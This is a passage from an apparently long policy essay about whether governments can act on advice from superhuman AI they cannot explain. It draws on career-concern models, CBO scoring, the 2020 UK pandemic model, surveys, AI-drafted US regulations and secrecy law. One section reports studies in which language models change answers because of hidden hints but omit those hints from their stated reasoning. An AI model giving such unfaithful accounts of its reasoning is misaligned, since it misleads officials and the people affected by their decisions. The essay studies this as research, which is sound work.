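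Suppose the vets' employer sees each diagnosis and later learns whether the herd was diseased. A vet who calls a diseased herd healthy must be bad, because a good vet would have recognised the disease, but a vet who calls a healthy herd diseased might easily be good. Even a vet who believes that a herd is healthy is therefore safer calling it diseased. As a result, every vet always says "diseased". They are right half the time, and the employer learns nothing about which vets are good.

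Suppose the employer learns only whether each vet was right, not what the vet said. The vets can then do no better than follow their own judgment. They are right five times in eight, and the employer gradually finds out who is good.

When people can see the decision, conformity arises when one answer is much better evidence of ability than the other. In this example, it disappears if good vets also recognise at least three-quarters of healthy herds.

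Surprising advice is harder for a minister to act on because voters probably expect a competent minister to do roughly what respected human experts recommend. A superhuman adviser is most useful when it disagrees with those experts, but that is also when following its advice makes a minister look least competent.

Keeping decisions secret would remove the pressure in Prat's model, but a minister could not hide the slaughter of every cow in two counties. Hiding the adviser's role would be easier. The other remedy is to make results visible sooner. Prat finds that openness about decisions is less harmful when people are more likely to see the consequences, because the fear of visible failure discourages conformity. The paper's example is a health reform, whose provisions the public can see immediately but whose effects take years to develop.

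### A worked example

A simple calculation can combine the accuracy of the advice, the timing of the results and the value of an explanation. It is illustrative and does not come from either model. It treats the voters' rule as fixed instead of deriving it from their beliefs.

In a hypothetical case, voters and their leader both think policy A has a 70% chance of being best and policy B a 30% chance. The leader then consults an AI adviser that is right 95% of the time, and it recommends B. The adviser would correctly recommend B in 0.3 × 0.95 = 28.5% of cases and wrongly recommend it in 0.7 × 0.05 = 3.5%. It would therefore recommend B in 32% of cases overall, so the leader should now be 28.5/32, or about 89%, confident in B.

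Choosing the best policy is worth 1 to the leader, and re-election is worth 2. With probability *q*, voters learn before the election which policy was best and re-elect a leader who chose it. Otherwise, they re-elect only a leader who chose A.

- Following the advice is worth 0.89 + 2 × 0.89*q*. The leader probably gets the policy right but keeps the job only if voters find out in time.
- Choosing A is worth 0.11 + 2 × (0.11*q* + 1 − *q*). The leader probably gets the policy wrong but keeps the job if voters don't find out.

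Following the advice is better for the leader only if *q* exceeds about 34%. The table gives the same calculation for better and worse advisers.

| Adviser's accuracy | Leader's confidence in B | Lowest *q* at which the leader follows the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 63% | 69% |
| 90% | 79% | 44% |
| 95% | 89% | 34% |
| 99% | 98% | 27% |
| 100% | 100% | 25% |

Raising the advice's accuracy from 80% to 95% halves the required chance that voters find out in time. Even perfect advice lowers it only to 25%, because a leader who is certain that B is right will still lose the election if nobody else learns this before the vote.

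The result also depends on how much the leader wants to win. If re-election were worth 1 instead of 2, the 95%-accurate adviser would need a *q* of only 12%. If the leader cared only about re-election, the adviser would need a *q* of 56%.

An explanation can make up for late results. Suppose *q* is 10%, but the leader can offer an explanation that might persuade voters to support B before they see the outcome. The leader then follows the 95%-accurate adviser if the explanation has more than about a 48% chance of working. Perfect advice would lower that threshold only to about a third, so at this *q* greater accuracy cannot fully replace an explanation.

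The cattle minister's position is worse in one respect, because a successful slaughter looks the same as a pointless one. If voters could never learn anything from the outcome, she would need an explanation with a 61% chance of persuading them. But they would notice if she spared the herds and an epidemic followed. Even if voters could never learn whether a slaughter was necessary, she would follow the advice without any explanation if they had more than about a 68% chance of learning before the election whether sparing the herds was a mistake. A fast-spreading disease and a distant election raise that chance, which could push her into acting on advice that she can't defend.

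The fixed rule makes voters more stubborn than they need to be. Voters who knew that the adviser had recommended B, and who trusted its record as much as the leader does, would also be 89% confident in B and would have no reason to prefer a leader who chose A. A track record could therefore persuade them, whether or not it satisfies people's moral claim to reasons. But voters may not have heard of the record, or may not believe it.

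### What a legislature can find out

Legislatures can examine a policy sooner than voters can, and in more detail. Members could use written questions to establish facts, such as whether the ministry used an AI adviser, what officials asked it, what it cost and how often it had been right. In a hearing, they can follow up on evasive answers and call both the officials who operated the adviser and outside vets who think it is wrong. Committees of the US Congress can also subpoena documents.

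Members can use budget votes to bargain. The minister needs money to compensate farmers, and parliament could withhold it until she releases the adviser's test results. It could also fund only one county at first.

None of this can make the minister give a reason she doesn't have. But a legislature, unlike a court, can decide for itself what justification to accept. A majority may approve the slaughter because it trusts the minister, and no judge will review whether that was rational. In parliamentary systems, the majority usually comes from her own party or coalition. Where her opponents control the legislature, as often happens in the United States, they may care more about showing on television that she can't explain the advice than about whether it is good.

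Members could also question the adviser through her officials. They might ask what it would recommend if vaccines cost half as much, or if the disease had not yet reached the second county, and then check the facts that affected its recommendation.

### How Congress came to accept budget scores

Legislators already depend on models that hardly any of them could follow. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what proposed laws would cost the US government, a practice known as scoring. For a health bill, its analysts simulate how millions of people and employers would respond to new prices and subsidies. If the estimate puts a bill over budget, opponents in the Senate can often block it unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to waive the budget rules.

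Congress set up the office in 1974, during a struggle with President Nixon over spending, because it did not want to depend on the White House's figures. This origin helps explain why members accept the scores. The office works for them, and leaders of both chambers choose its director. It publishes its main assumptions with its larger estimates and reports on the accuracy of its past projections. Members who dislike a score can ask the staff what accounts for the cost, change the bill and request a new estimate. Both parties also benefit from a neutral source of estimates, since otherwise each would bring its own numbers.

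Members of Congress do not always defer to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). In March 2017 the CBO estimated that a Republican health bill would leave 24 million more people without insurance by 2026. The House passed an amended version in May without waiting for a new estimate. In 2025 the Senate majority measured its tax bill against a baseline it chose itself, which made extending existing tax cuts appear to cost almost nothing. Some members have also proposed requiring the CBO to publish its models.

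The analysts who run the CBO's models understand them, though most legislators do not. An analyst can tell a committee that a bill is expensive because employers would stop offering insurance, and other economists can dispute this. Nobody could give such an explanation for an AI adviser whose reasoning no human understands. Still, many members rely on the CBO's cost estimates without hearing the analyst's explanation, which means that much of their trust is in the CBO as an institution.

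A legislature could build a similar institution around AI. Tshilidzi Marwala argues in United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* that AI powerful enough to make important decisions is also powerful enough to scrutinise them, and calls for wider access to such tools. Members could ask their own AI adviser about the minister's plan, much as Congress uses the CBO to check the president's budget. If the two advisers disagreed, parliament would at least know that the question was open. Agreement would be less informative if both came from the same company or had been trained on the same data.

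### The British pandemic model

The CBO earned its position over decades, but in March 2020 British politicians relied on a model's results within days. A team at Imperial College London led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson estimated that Covid-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if nobody did anything to stop it. Milder measures, such as isolating the sick and protecting the old, might halve the deaths, but patients would still overwhelm hospitals. The team published its report on March 16, and the prime minister announced a lockdown a week later.

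Few people outside the team had seen the code. Ferguson wrote that week that he had written it more than 13 years earlier to model influenza, and that it consisted of thousands of undocumented lines. The team released a tidied version in late April. Some programmers harshly criticised its quality, but a Cambridge researcher later ran it and reproduced the report's main results. Reproducing the results did not show that the model's assumptions about the virus or people's behaviour were right.

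Parliament had little opportunity to object. Ministers issued the English lockdown rules on March 26 under an existing public health law, and the House of Commons did not vote to approve them until May 4. Members could question Ferguson when he gave evidence to a select committee on March 25, but the lockdown had already begun.

The model's code was obscure, but anyone could follow the argument that each infected person would infect several others, some of them would need intensive care, and there would not be enough beds. People could also compare this with the news from Italian hospitals. Other British teams had reached similar conclusions with their own models. Politicians therefore had reasons for a lockdown that did not depend on trusting Ferguson's program, even if they relied on it for the numbers.

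An even closer precedent for the cattle minister is Britain's foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, when modellers including Ferguson advised the government to kill healthy animals on farms next to infected ones. The government did so, although many vets objected, and experts still disagree about how much the extra killing helped. The governing Labour Party comfortably won a general election that June, before the epidemic had ended. Most voters did not farm, so a policy unpopular in the countryside was not necessarily unpopular nationally. Here too the modellers could explain their advice, since disease obviously spreads between neighbouring farms.

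### A market that lasted one news cycle

Politicians can also reject an opaque source of advice before it has given any. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was preparing to open the Policy Analysis Market, where traders would bet on political, economic and military developments in the Middle East. The prices would serve as forecasts. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens sells for 30 cents, traders as a group put the chance at roughly 30%. Such a price combines what many people know, and nobody can fully explain why it is 30 cents rather than 20.

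On July 28, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan attacked the project, saying the government was setting up a betting parlour for terrorism. The project's website had given the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and the overthrow of Jordan's king as examples of possible bets. The Pentagon cancelled the market the next day, before anyone had made a trade.

The market's accuracy played little part in the dispute. Its defenders could point out that similar markets had predicted American elections well, but it was much easier to explain on television that somebody might profit from a murder. The project also lacked the protection that the CBO has, because it belonged to the executive, and the office in charge of it had already angered Congress with a plan for mass surveillance. Members had never used its forecasts, so they lost nothing by ending it.

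An AI adviser could fail in the same way if the public first heard of it through its most shocking answer. Governments might avoid this by using it for years on routine questions, such as how much vaccine to order, so that legislators relied on it before it recommended anything drastic.

### What voters think of AI in government

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, surveyed about 1,200 people in Britain to test how people react when governments use AI. Each person read three short descriptions of how the government handled taxes, welfare claims and the risk assessments behind bail decisions. Some versions described only human officials. Others described AI and its benefits, and some of these added a warning that people could not understand the AI's decisions, could not challenge them, or could no longer manage without it.

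Learning about the benefits alone raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. But it also increased people's sense of losing control over government decisions by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. With the warning that nobody could see how the AI decided, this feeling rose from 4.14 under human officials to 5.43, and trust fell below its level under human officials. Roughly two-thirds of the people who read any of the warnings wanted the state to use less AI.

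These results should worry the minister, because an opposition party would willingly give voters such a warning about the cattle adviser. But they may overstate her problem. The AI in the descriptions performed the government's tasks, whereas hers only advises. The warning about opacity also raised concerns about privacy, and nobody read about a human expert whose reasoning was just as obscure. One of the two questions about trust was whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", so news of a faster service was almost certain to improve the score.

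People seem to care about how the government treats them as well as whether it gets the answer right. In experiments reported in *What Do People Want From Algorithms?* (2025), people found government algorithms more acceptable if those affected received notice, an explanation and a chance to be heard, and if a human took part in the decision. Accuracy mattered most for whether people considered an algorithm efficient. The minister could offer farmers a hearing and put a vet in charge even without being able to explain the advice.

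Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested another way to win over people who dislike a decision. An AI interviewer collected people's personal experiences of policy issues, and a visual display showed these alongside predicted support for each policy. All 181 participants then encountered decisions that went against their preferences. Those who had explored the display considered the decisions more legitimate and trusted the process more. A farmer might accept the slaughter more readily after hearing from somebody who lost a herd in the last epidemic. But the study was small, and its participants did not stand to lose their livelihoods.

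Experience with AI may not change many minds by itself. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) summarises an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv, who hired more than 1,500 workers and gave some a human manager and others an algorithm. When the researchers asked the workers weeks later about AI in public policy, their views differed little by the type of manager they had worked for. Factual information about the technology had a significant effect. This is mildly encouraging for a minister who wants to publish her AI adviser's record, since voters might respond to it even if they have never seen the adviser work.

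Voters might not all respond alike. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* (2024) surveyed 703 people during a political crisis in Israel and found that support differed between left and right. If one party became associated with AI advice, the other party's voters might reject the advice however good its record.

### Who gets the blame when advice fails

Many legal scholars have worried that officials will use algorithms as political cover. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested whether the public blames officials less when they follow an algorithm.

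Researchers told two samples of Americans, with 923 and 1,842 people, about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then killed a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone, and in others an algorithm, a probation officer or both recommended probation or prison. Participants then rated how much they blamed the judge.

People blamed a judge who had followed the algorithm about 9% more than one who had decided alone, and a judge who had overruled it about 6% more. They also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce the blame they placed on the judge. The effects were small, disappeared in a third sample, and did not change how likely people were to vote for the judge. Some people blamed the judge more for agreeing with the algorithm because they thought the judge had given up the duty to decide.

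This suggests that people would judge a minister about as harshly for following bad advice from an AI as for making the same mistake alone. The experiment is less informative about how they would judge her before the result is known, because every version ended in a death. It also used an ordinary algorithm from computer scientists and criminal justice experts. People might judge a minister differently for ignoring an adviser that everybody knew to be far better than any human.

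Judges may still believe that an algorithm protects them from blame. Ozer and colleagues cite Alex Albright's research on bail in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expect less blame for a decision when the recommendation supports it. If so, they are relying on protection that the public may not give them.

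### The Swedish prime minister's chatbots

Leaders can get into trouble just for asking an AI. In an interview published on August 3, 2025, Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson said he often used AI tools for a second opinion. Danh (2025) reports in *AI in government?* that he asked them what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. According to PC Gamer, he used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat.

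The reaction was hostile. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, warned that relying on such tools for simple things could lead to overconfidence in them, and said "We didn't vote for ChatGPT." Critics objected that the tools were unreliable and that Swedes had got an adviser they hadn't elected, and they did not have to identify a bad decision that the chatbots had caused.

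Kristersson had described a modest use of AI. He asked what other countries had done, as he might ask a research assistant, and he could check the answers. A leader who announced a drastic policy that only an AI could justify would presumably face much stronger criticism. But Kristersson was using general-purpose chatbots in 2025, which had no published record on questions of government, so the episode is weak evidence of how voters would treat an adviser that had outperformed the government's own experts for years.

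### Officials who protect themselves

Ministers also depend on civil servants, who fear blame even though they don't face voters. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration about defensive decisions. A manager makes a defensive decision by choosing an option for self-protection over the one they believe is best for the organisation. On average, the managers said 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been at least partly defensive. Eighty percent reported at least one such decision, and 17% reported five or more.

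The true figures may well be higher. Each manager forwarded the emailed survey invitation to the next level down, so managers who feared embarrassing answers could choose not to pass it on. People also tend to under-report such behaviour, even in anonymous surveys. But the survey covered only one organisation and relied on managers to judge their own motives.

Managers made more defensive decisions in teams that responded to failure by looking for somebody to blame. A later experiment in *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) tested what causes this by giving 315 managers in a large organisation invented scenarios. Defensive choices increased only when people felt unsafe speaking up and their leader also seemed insincere. The researchers put the cost of defensive decisions in that organisation at 10.8% of its annual revenue, which they describe as a first estimate.

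This habit seems likely to lead officials to reject unexplainable advice. An official could privately believe the cattle adviser and still recommend vaccination, because every textbook supports it and no inquiry would criticise it. If the disease spread, the official could say that anybody would have done the same.

Following an AI can also become the way for officials to protect themselves from blame. Artinger and colleagues describe managers who hire consultants after making up their minds, so that they have somebody to blame if things go wrong. An AI adviser with an excellent record could serve the same purpose for less money. Once most ministries followed it, an official who overruled it and turned out to be wrong would look reckless.

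Officials do not seem to defer to algorithms automatically. In three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (*Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, 2021) did not find that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. The civil servants took part shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to check childcare benefits, which may have made them unusually careful.

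A ministry's rules can make one choice safer for its officials than another. The Home Office asks caseworkers for a reason only when they reject a recommendation, so accepting is the safer choice. If the cattle ministry made its vets sign a detailed justification for every herd they condemned, the vets would protect themselves by leaving the herds alone, even if most of them privately thought the adviser was right.

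## Reasons supplied after the advice

In 480 BC, with a Persian army marching towards Greece, the Athenians asked the oracle at Delphi what to do. According to book 7 of Herodotus's *Histories*, the priestess first told their envoys to flee to the ends of the earth. When they begged for something better, she gave them verses without explaining them. The verses promised that a "wooden wall" would keep them safe, and said that "divine Salamis", an island near Athens, would bring death to women's sons.

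The assembly then debated the verses. Some older men thought the wall was the thorn hedge that had once surrounded the Acropolis, the city's fortified hill, and wanted to make a stand there. Others thought it meant the fleet. The professional oracle interpreters expected a defeat at sea and advised everyone to leave and settle in another country. Themistocles, a rising politician, replied that a god who foresaw an Athenian disaster would have called Salamis cruel rather than divine, so the dead would be Persians. The assembly preferred his reading and voted to fight at sea, and the Greek fleet won at Salamis that autumn.

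The verses fitted at least three policies, so they could not settle the debate. But Themistocles could also defend his policy without them. A few years earlier he had persuaded the Athenians to spend the profits of a silver mine on about 200 warships, so they were much better placed to fight at sea than on land. (Herodotus wrote about fifty years later, and some historians suspect that somebody improved the verses after the battle.)

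A modern leader could do something similar with an AI adviser, by taking its advice and defending the decision on other grounds.

### Finding a decision and defending it

Because courts mostly examine what supports a decision rather than how somebody reached it, the cattle minister could look for her own evidence, as the securities regulator's officials did. Suppose she sends vets to take blood samples in the two counties. Nobody had thought of testing healthy-looking animals so far from the last outbreak, but 30 of the first 50 herds tested carry the disease. She can now cite the blood tests instead of explaining how the adviser knew.

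This works because people can often check a suggestion far more easily than they could have found it. The vets could test fifty herds, even though they could not have tested every herd in the country. The minister could also ask the adviser what evidence would convince a sceptical vet and where to look for it.

Citing the tests is honest if they affect her decision. If she would have slaughtered the herds even if the samples had come back clean, the tests are not her reason, and presenting them as such would resemble the pretext in the census case. She also needs the results before she signs the order, since under a rule like *Chenery* a court would ignore reasons she found later.

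Sometimes there is no separate argument to find. If the disease is at too early a stage for blood tests to detect, for example, the minister has only the adviser's track record to go on. This will probably happen more often as advisers improve, because some of their most valuable advice will concern things that people can't check in time.

Or the vets may find a good argument for doing something else. Suppose they confirm that feed from one mill spread the disease. That would justify killing the herds that ate the feed, perhaps a third of the cattle in the two counties, but not the other herds. The minister may settle for this smaller slaughter because she can defend it. If the adviser was right about the other herds, the epidemic will continue.

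A public reason also applies to cases the adviser left out. If an official cites contaminated feed to justify slaughter in two counties, farmers there will ask why she has spared a third that bought feed from the same mill. The adviser may have had good grounds for omitting it, but the official does not know what they were. In *Giving Reasons* (1995), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that people who give a reason commit themselves, at least provisionally, to following it in other cases.

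### American agencies and AI-written rules

If the minister's staff cannot find a good argument, they could ask an AI to write one. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, warns that language models will probably produce weak but "colorable" arguments on request, ones just plausible enough to put to a court. He found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 generally declined to make objectively wrong legal arguments when its instructions told it to be candid, but an argument can be weak without being objectively wrong.

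American agencies have begun to use AI to help write rules. In the summer of 2025 the Washington Post obtained a plan by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting team, to repeal half of all federal regulations by January 2026. AI would do most of the research and writing. According to Ascher and Lewis's *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, the plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each proposed repeal and a hundredth of a second for each public comment.

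DOGE presented its tool SweetREX to the federal housing department that summer. Christopher Sweet, an undergraduate working with DOGE, had built it mainly on Google's Gemini model. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) reports that it looked for rules that imposed costs on businesses, limited innovation or used racial classifications. For each rule, it recommended keeping it, deleting it or deleting part of it. Lawyers were to review the recommendations and staff were to make the final decision, but under instructions obtained by FedScoop, staff were to treat elimination as "the default case" (*DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*).

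The presentation claimed that SweetREX would cut the time needed to make a rule by at least 90%, and the time needed to analyse more than 100,000 comments from 36 hours to 2.4. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the 36-hour figure was badly wrong, because this work often took weeks even for rules the department wanted to issue quickly.

It is unclear how much SweetREX has done. The Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA* says DOGE used it to review more than a thousand sections of housing regulations and reportedly to write every deregulation at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises lenders. But FedScoop's source could not tell from the documents whether any housing rule was based on the tool's recommendations. The housing department does not list SweetREX in its inventory of AI uses, and its press office did not answer questions about it.

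The Department of Transportation went further by having AI write the documents themselves. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that more than 100 employees had attended a demonstration of Gemini the month before. The presenter said it could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations, and one employee recalled him dismissing most of what goes into their explanatory preambles as "word salad". Gemini produced what looked like a proposed rule but seemed to lack the regulation's text. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that rules need only be "good enough". One employee said the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule.

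Other agencies have acknowledged narrower uses. The Treasury reported a tool that identifies regulations to repeal and drafts regulatory documents. The Environmental Protection Agency plans to sort comments with AI but says people will still supervise the process. Records described in Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* confirm that the Department of Veterans Affairs used AI in repealing guidance documents. The records were released to a group that often sues the administration.

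Several former officials told Bloomberg in August 2026 that courts might overturn actions in which AI played a part, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Mike Horton, the transportation department's former acting AI chief, compared the department's plan to having a high school intern write the rules and predicted that people would get hurt.

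An early test partly supported such doubts. *AI-Generated Regulation* (Raso 2025) had a model draft a final rule and compared it with the one the transportation department had issued. The draft was superficial, and the model seemed to be influenced more by the number of commenters who took a position than by the quality of their arguments. Later models can write far more thorough documents, which would fix the superficiality but might only hide any undue weight given to the number of commenters.

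### Why challengers may have nothing to plead

A rule's opponents could object in court to the way an agency used AI, but only if they knew about it. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, explains in an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) that agencies do not say which rules they wrote with AI, and that readers cannot reliably recognise AI-generated text. Challengers therefore lack the facts that a lawsuit has to allege. Because courts presume that officials have acted properly, challengers are also unlikely to get access to internal files on suspicion alone.

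Challengers can still attack the published reasons as inadequate, but they cannot show that nobody at the agency thought about those reasons before signing. Ascher and Lewis believe such proof would matter legally, because an agency that rubber-stamps a model's output has failed in its duty to deliberate and risks a finding that its reasons were "contrived".

Opponents have tried to get the facts in other ways. Student Defense, a legal group, is suing over the Education Department's alleged use of AI to review and answer comments. Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, suggests using the comment process itself, since anyone can submit a comment asking whether the agency used AI, what instructions it gave and how staff checked the output. The agency probably has to give a reasoned reply to the legal arguments for disclosure. This might force some agencies to disclose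 their use of AI or refuse on the record, but an agency could still give an incomplete answer and expect nobody to notice.

Dooling thinks officials who have a duty to give reasons are not allowed to let anyone outside the agency write them, whether a lobbyist, a contractor or a machine. She points out in *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand* that judges sometimes change their minds about a case because the opinion they planned turns out to be impossible to write. Officials who skip the writing may never discover such problems. She would not let them edit a machine's draft either, because busy people tend to accept the framing in front of them.

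This is a demanding rule, and agencies have been breaking it with human contractors for years. Officials can also think hard about a draft they did not write, particularly if they are looking for reasons to reject it. But few will do so if their managers want a rule in 20 minutes. Officials would face the same pressure under Nevada's plan for unemployment benefits. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) describes the plan, in which an AI drafts rulings on disputed claims and an official signs or revises them. This should cut the time for each ruling from three hours to five minutes.

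Australian law gives challengers more grounds. In *Tickner v Chapman*, a case about a bridge near land that Aboriginal women considered sacred, judges held that the minister had to consider the public's submissions personally and could not rely on somebody else's summary. A minister under that duty could have an AI write the reasons afterwards but could not have it consider the submissions for them. Proving that a minister broke the duty would still be difficult.

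### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

Today's language models can usually write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. If this showed how the model reached its advice, the minister could publish it. Ping's *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results* considers whether such reasoning could satisfy American administrative law. To satisfy it, the model's decisions would have to fit the evidence, and its explanations would need enough detail for someone else to reproduce the result, at least in theory. Under the *Chenery* rule, the explanations would also have to match the reasoning the model actually followed.

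Ping concludes that models do not yet meet this standard. Writing out steps makes them more accurate on some problems but can also make them more confident at each step, so invented facts are harder to detect. Ping worries most about officials who trust a plausible explanation that has little to do with the real reason for a decision.

To test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what led to its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint pointing to a particular answer, such as a remark that the user favours it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, and an honest account of its reasoning should include the hint. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in only 25% of such cases and in DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer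 than reasoning that included it.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so some models did much better than those in the earlier study. But a keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages that models write before they answer, and in only 28.6% of the answers. An official who reads only the final memo would therefore usually not learn about the hint.

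The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites research in which leading models were asked whether X was greater than Y and, separately, whether Y was greater than X, and sometimes answered yes to both. The models wrote out reasoning for each answer, and it cannot all have been sound.

Research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) suggests that written reasoning is more reliable when a model could not solve the problem without it. This is encouraging for advice on a complicated epidemic, but *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that the less certain a model was of its answer, the less faithfully its reasoning accounted for that answer. It also found no consistent link between faithful reasoning and correct answers, so the adviser's success in eleven outbreaks out of twelve gives the minister little evidence about whether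 its memos are true accounts of its reasoning.

How much this matters depends on who makes the decision. If an AI decides a benefit claim and an official merely signs, the AI's reasons are the only ones, and a false account of them misleads the claimant. The minister can have reasons of her own. If she reads the two-page memo about contaminated feed, has her vets test the feed and orders the slaughter because of what they find, their findings are her reason, even if the feed had nothing to do with the adviser's recommendation. If she signs without checking, the memo may describe neither the adviser's reasoning nor hers.

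### When explanations become cheap

Courts' demand for reasons may have been useful partly because reasons took a lot of work to produce. Matthew Stephenson, a law professor at Harvard, developed this theory in *A Costly Signaling Theory of "Hard Look" Judicial Review* (2006). Judges often cannot tell whether a technical rule is good, but they can see whether the agency has produced a thorough explanation, which takes a great deal of staff time. An agency will do that work only for a rule it considers valuable, so judges can treat the effort as evidence that the agency values the rule, even if they cannot follow the details.

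Suppose a sound rule is worth 10 to an agency, a poor one is worth 3, and producing an explanation good enough for a court takes effort equivalent to 5. The agency gains 5 by defending the sound rule and would lose 2 by defending the poor one, so it defends only the sound rule. If AI reduces that effort to 1, the agency gains 9 from the sound rule and 2 from the poor one, so it defends both, and the explanation no longer helps a judge tell them apart.

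Judges could respond by demanding five times as much explanation, which would make explanations as expensive as before until AI became cheaper still, but someone would have to read it all. Court doctrines have already made preambles much longer (Phillips and Moffa 2026, *Regulatory History and Judicial Review*). Caputo gives the example of a recent air-quality rule that took three years and a 200-page preamble to change a single number, although the Act requires only a concise statement.

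Judges would do better to look for evidence that AI cannot easily produce, such as field tests. If the cattle minister pays vets to sample hundreds of herds before she acts, she shows that she takes the advice seriously, and the samples are informative in themselves.

Stephenson's signal was always imperfect, because it shows how much an agency wants a rule, which is useful only if agencies tend to want good rules. An agency that badly wanted to please an industry might value a poor rule at 10 and defend it however much work the explanation took.

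Some good advice also goes unused because defending it would take too much staff time. If an acceptable defence would take staff time worth twice as much as the advice, the ministry will not act on it. Making explanations easier to produce would remove this obstacle for good and bad advice alike.

### Using AI to test the reasons

AI could also make it easier to find flaws in an agency's reasons. Caputo argues that checking work generally takes less effort than producing it, so courts, legislators and the public could use AI to question records they have no time to read. A congressional aide might learn that a rule's benefits exceed its costs only if one assumes a particular value for each life saved, and see how the result changes with a different value. Caputo also points out that people often misreport their own reasons, so even before AI, agencies' stated reasons were less accurate than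 they seemed.

In the example above, an explanation costs 1, so a poor rule worth 3 is worth defending if it has better than a one-in-three chance of surviving in court. The agency would stop defending poor rules if opponents with AI could get more than two-thirds of them struck down. It would still defend sound rules, even if courts wrongly struck some down, because a sound rule worth 10 needs only a one-in-ten chance of surviving.

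It is unclear whether opponents could do this well. An AI can find contradictions, false citations and alternatives that the agency ignored, but the agency can run the same checks before publishing and fix any problems. Wealthy companies will be able to afford better tools than farmers can, as Caputo acknowledges. Judges' offices can be careless too. Pasquale mentions two federal judges whose staff used AI to draft orders that misquoted state law and attributed invented quotes to defendants.

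An argument that withstands serious criticism is worth something even if an AI wrote it after the decision. If the feed story is true and justifies the slaughter, farmers are not much worse off because the AI's advice was based on something else. But the farmers' own AI can test the story only against evidence they can get. It could compare the memo with the mill's delivery records and find that half the condemned herds never ate the feed. If the ministry has the only copy of those records, the farmers' AI can check little more than whether the memo is internally consistent.

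## War, intelligence and secret reasons

Governments routinely keep the evidence for their war and intelligence decisions secret, and the law usually lets them. Suppose an AI adviser tells an American president that a hostile state will attack a naval base within three days, and recommends bombing that state's missile sites first. The intelligence agencies see nothing unusual. The adviser has a good record, but nobody can follow its reasoning. A mistake could kill thousands, yet the president would have fewer legal duties to explain the decision than a drug regulator has when it demands extra tests.

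### Gaps in the law

The Administrative Procedure Act applies to agencies, and the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not one. In the 1990 census, the Commerce Department had counted federal employees stationed overseas, most of them military, as residents of their home states. Massachusetts lost a House seat as a result and argued that the method was arbitrary. The Court noted that the Act does not mention the president and declined to extend it to him without such a mention. Massachusetts could not challenge the department's figures under the Act either, because the department only reported them to the president, who took the final step of sending them to Congress.

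If an agency's AI recommends an attack and the president personally orders it, nobody can use the Act to challenge either the recommendation or the order. Courts can still consider whether a president has violated the Constitution and review what agencies do to carry out a president's instructions.

The Act also exempts military and foreign-affairs functions from its rulemaking procedure. A Pentagon rule may still have to pass the arbitrary-and-capricious test, but a separate provision excludes "military authority exercised in the field in time of war" from review under the Act.

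Even without these exemptions, few people could sue. American courts have generally refused to decide whether a war is lawful, either because the people suing had not suffered the right kind of injury or because judges thought the question belonged to the elected branches.

If a case goes ahead, the government can withhold evidence. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in the crash of a B-29 bomber asked for the air force's accident report. The air force said the plane had been testing secret equipment, and the Supreme Court let it withhold the report even though no judge had read it. The report became public about half a century later. It described mistakes and poor maintenance but gave no details of the secret equipment.

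### The Anthropic designation

Courts sometimes examine national security decisions. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set one aside in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*. The case concerned the AI company Anthropic, whose Claude models American defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not drop its two limits.

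On February 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for cases in which an adversary might sabotage military systems. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products.

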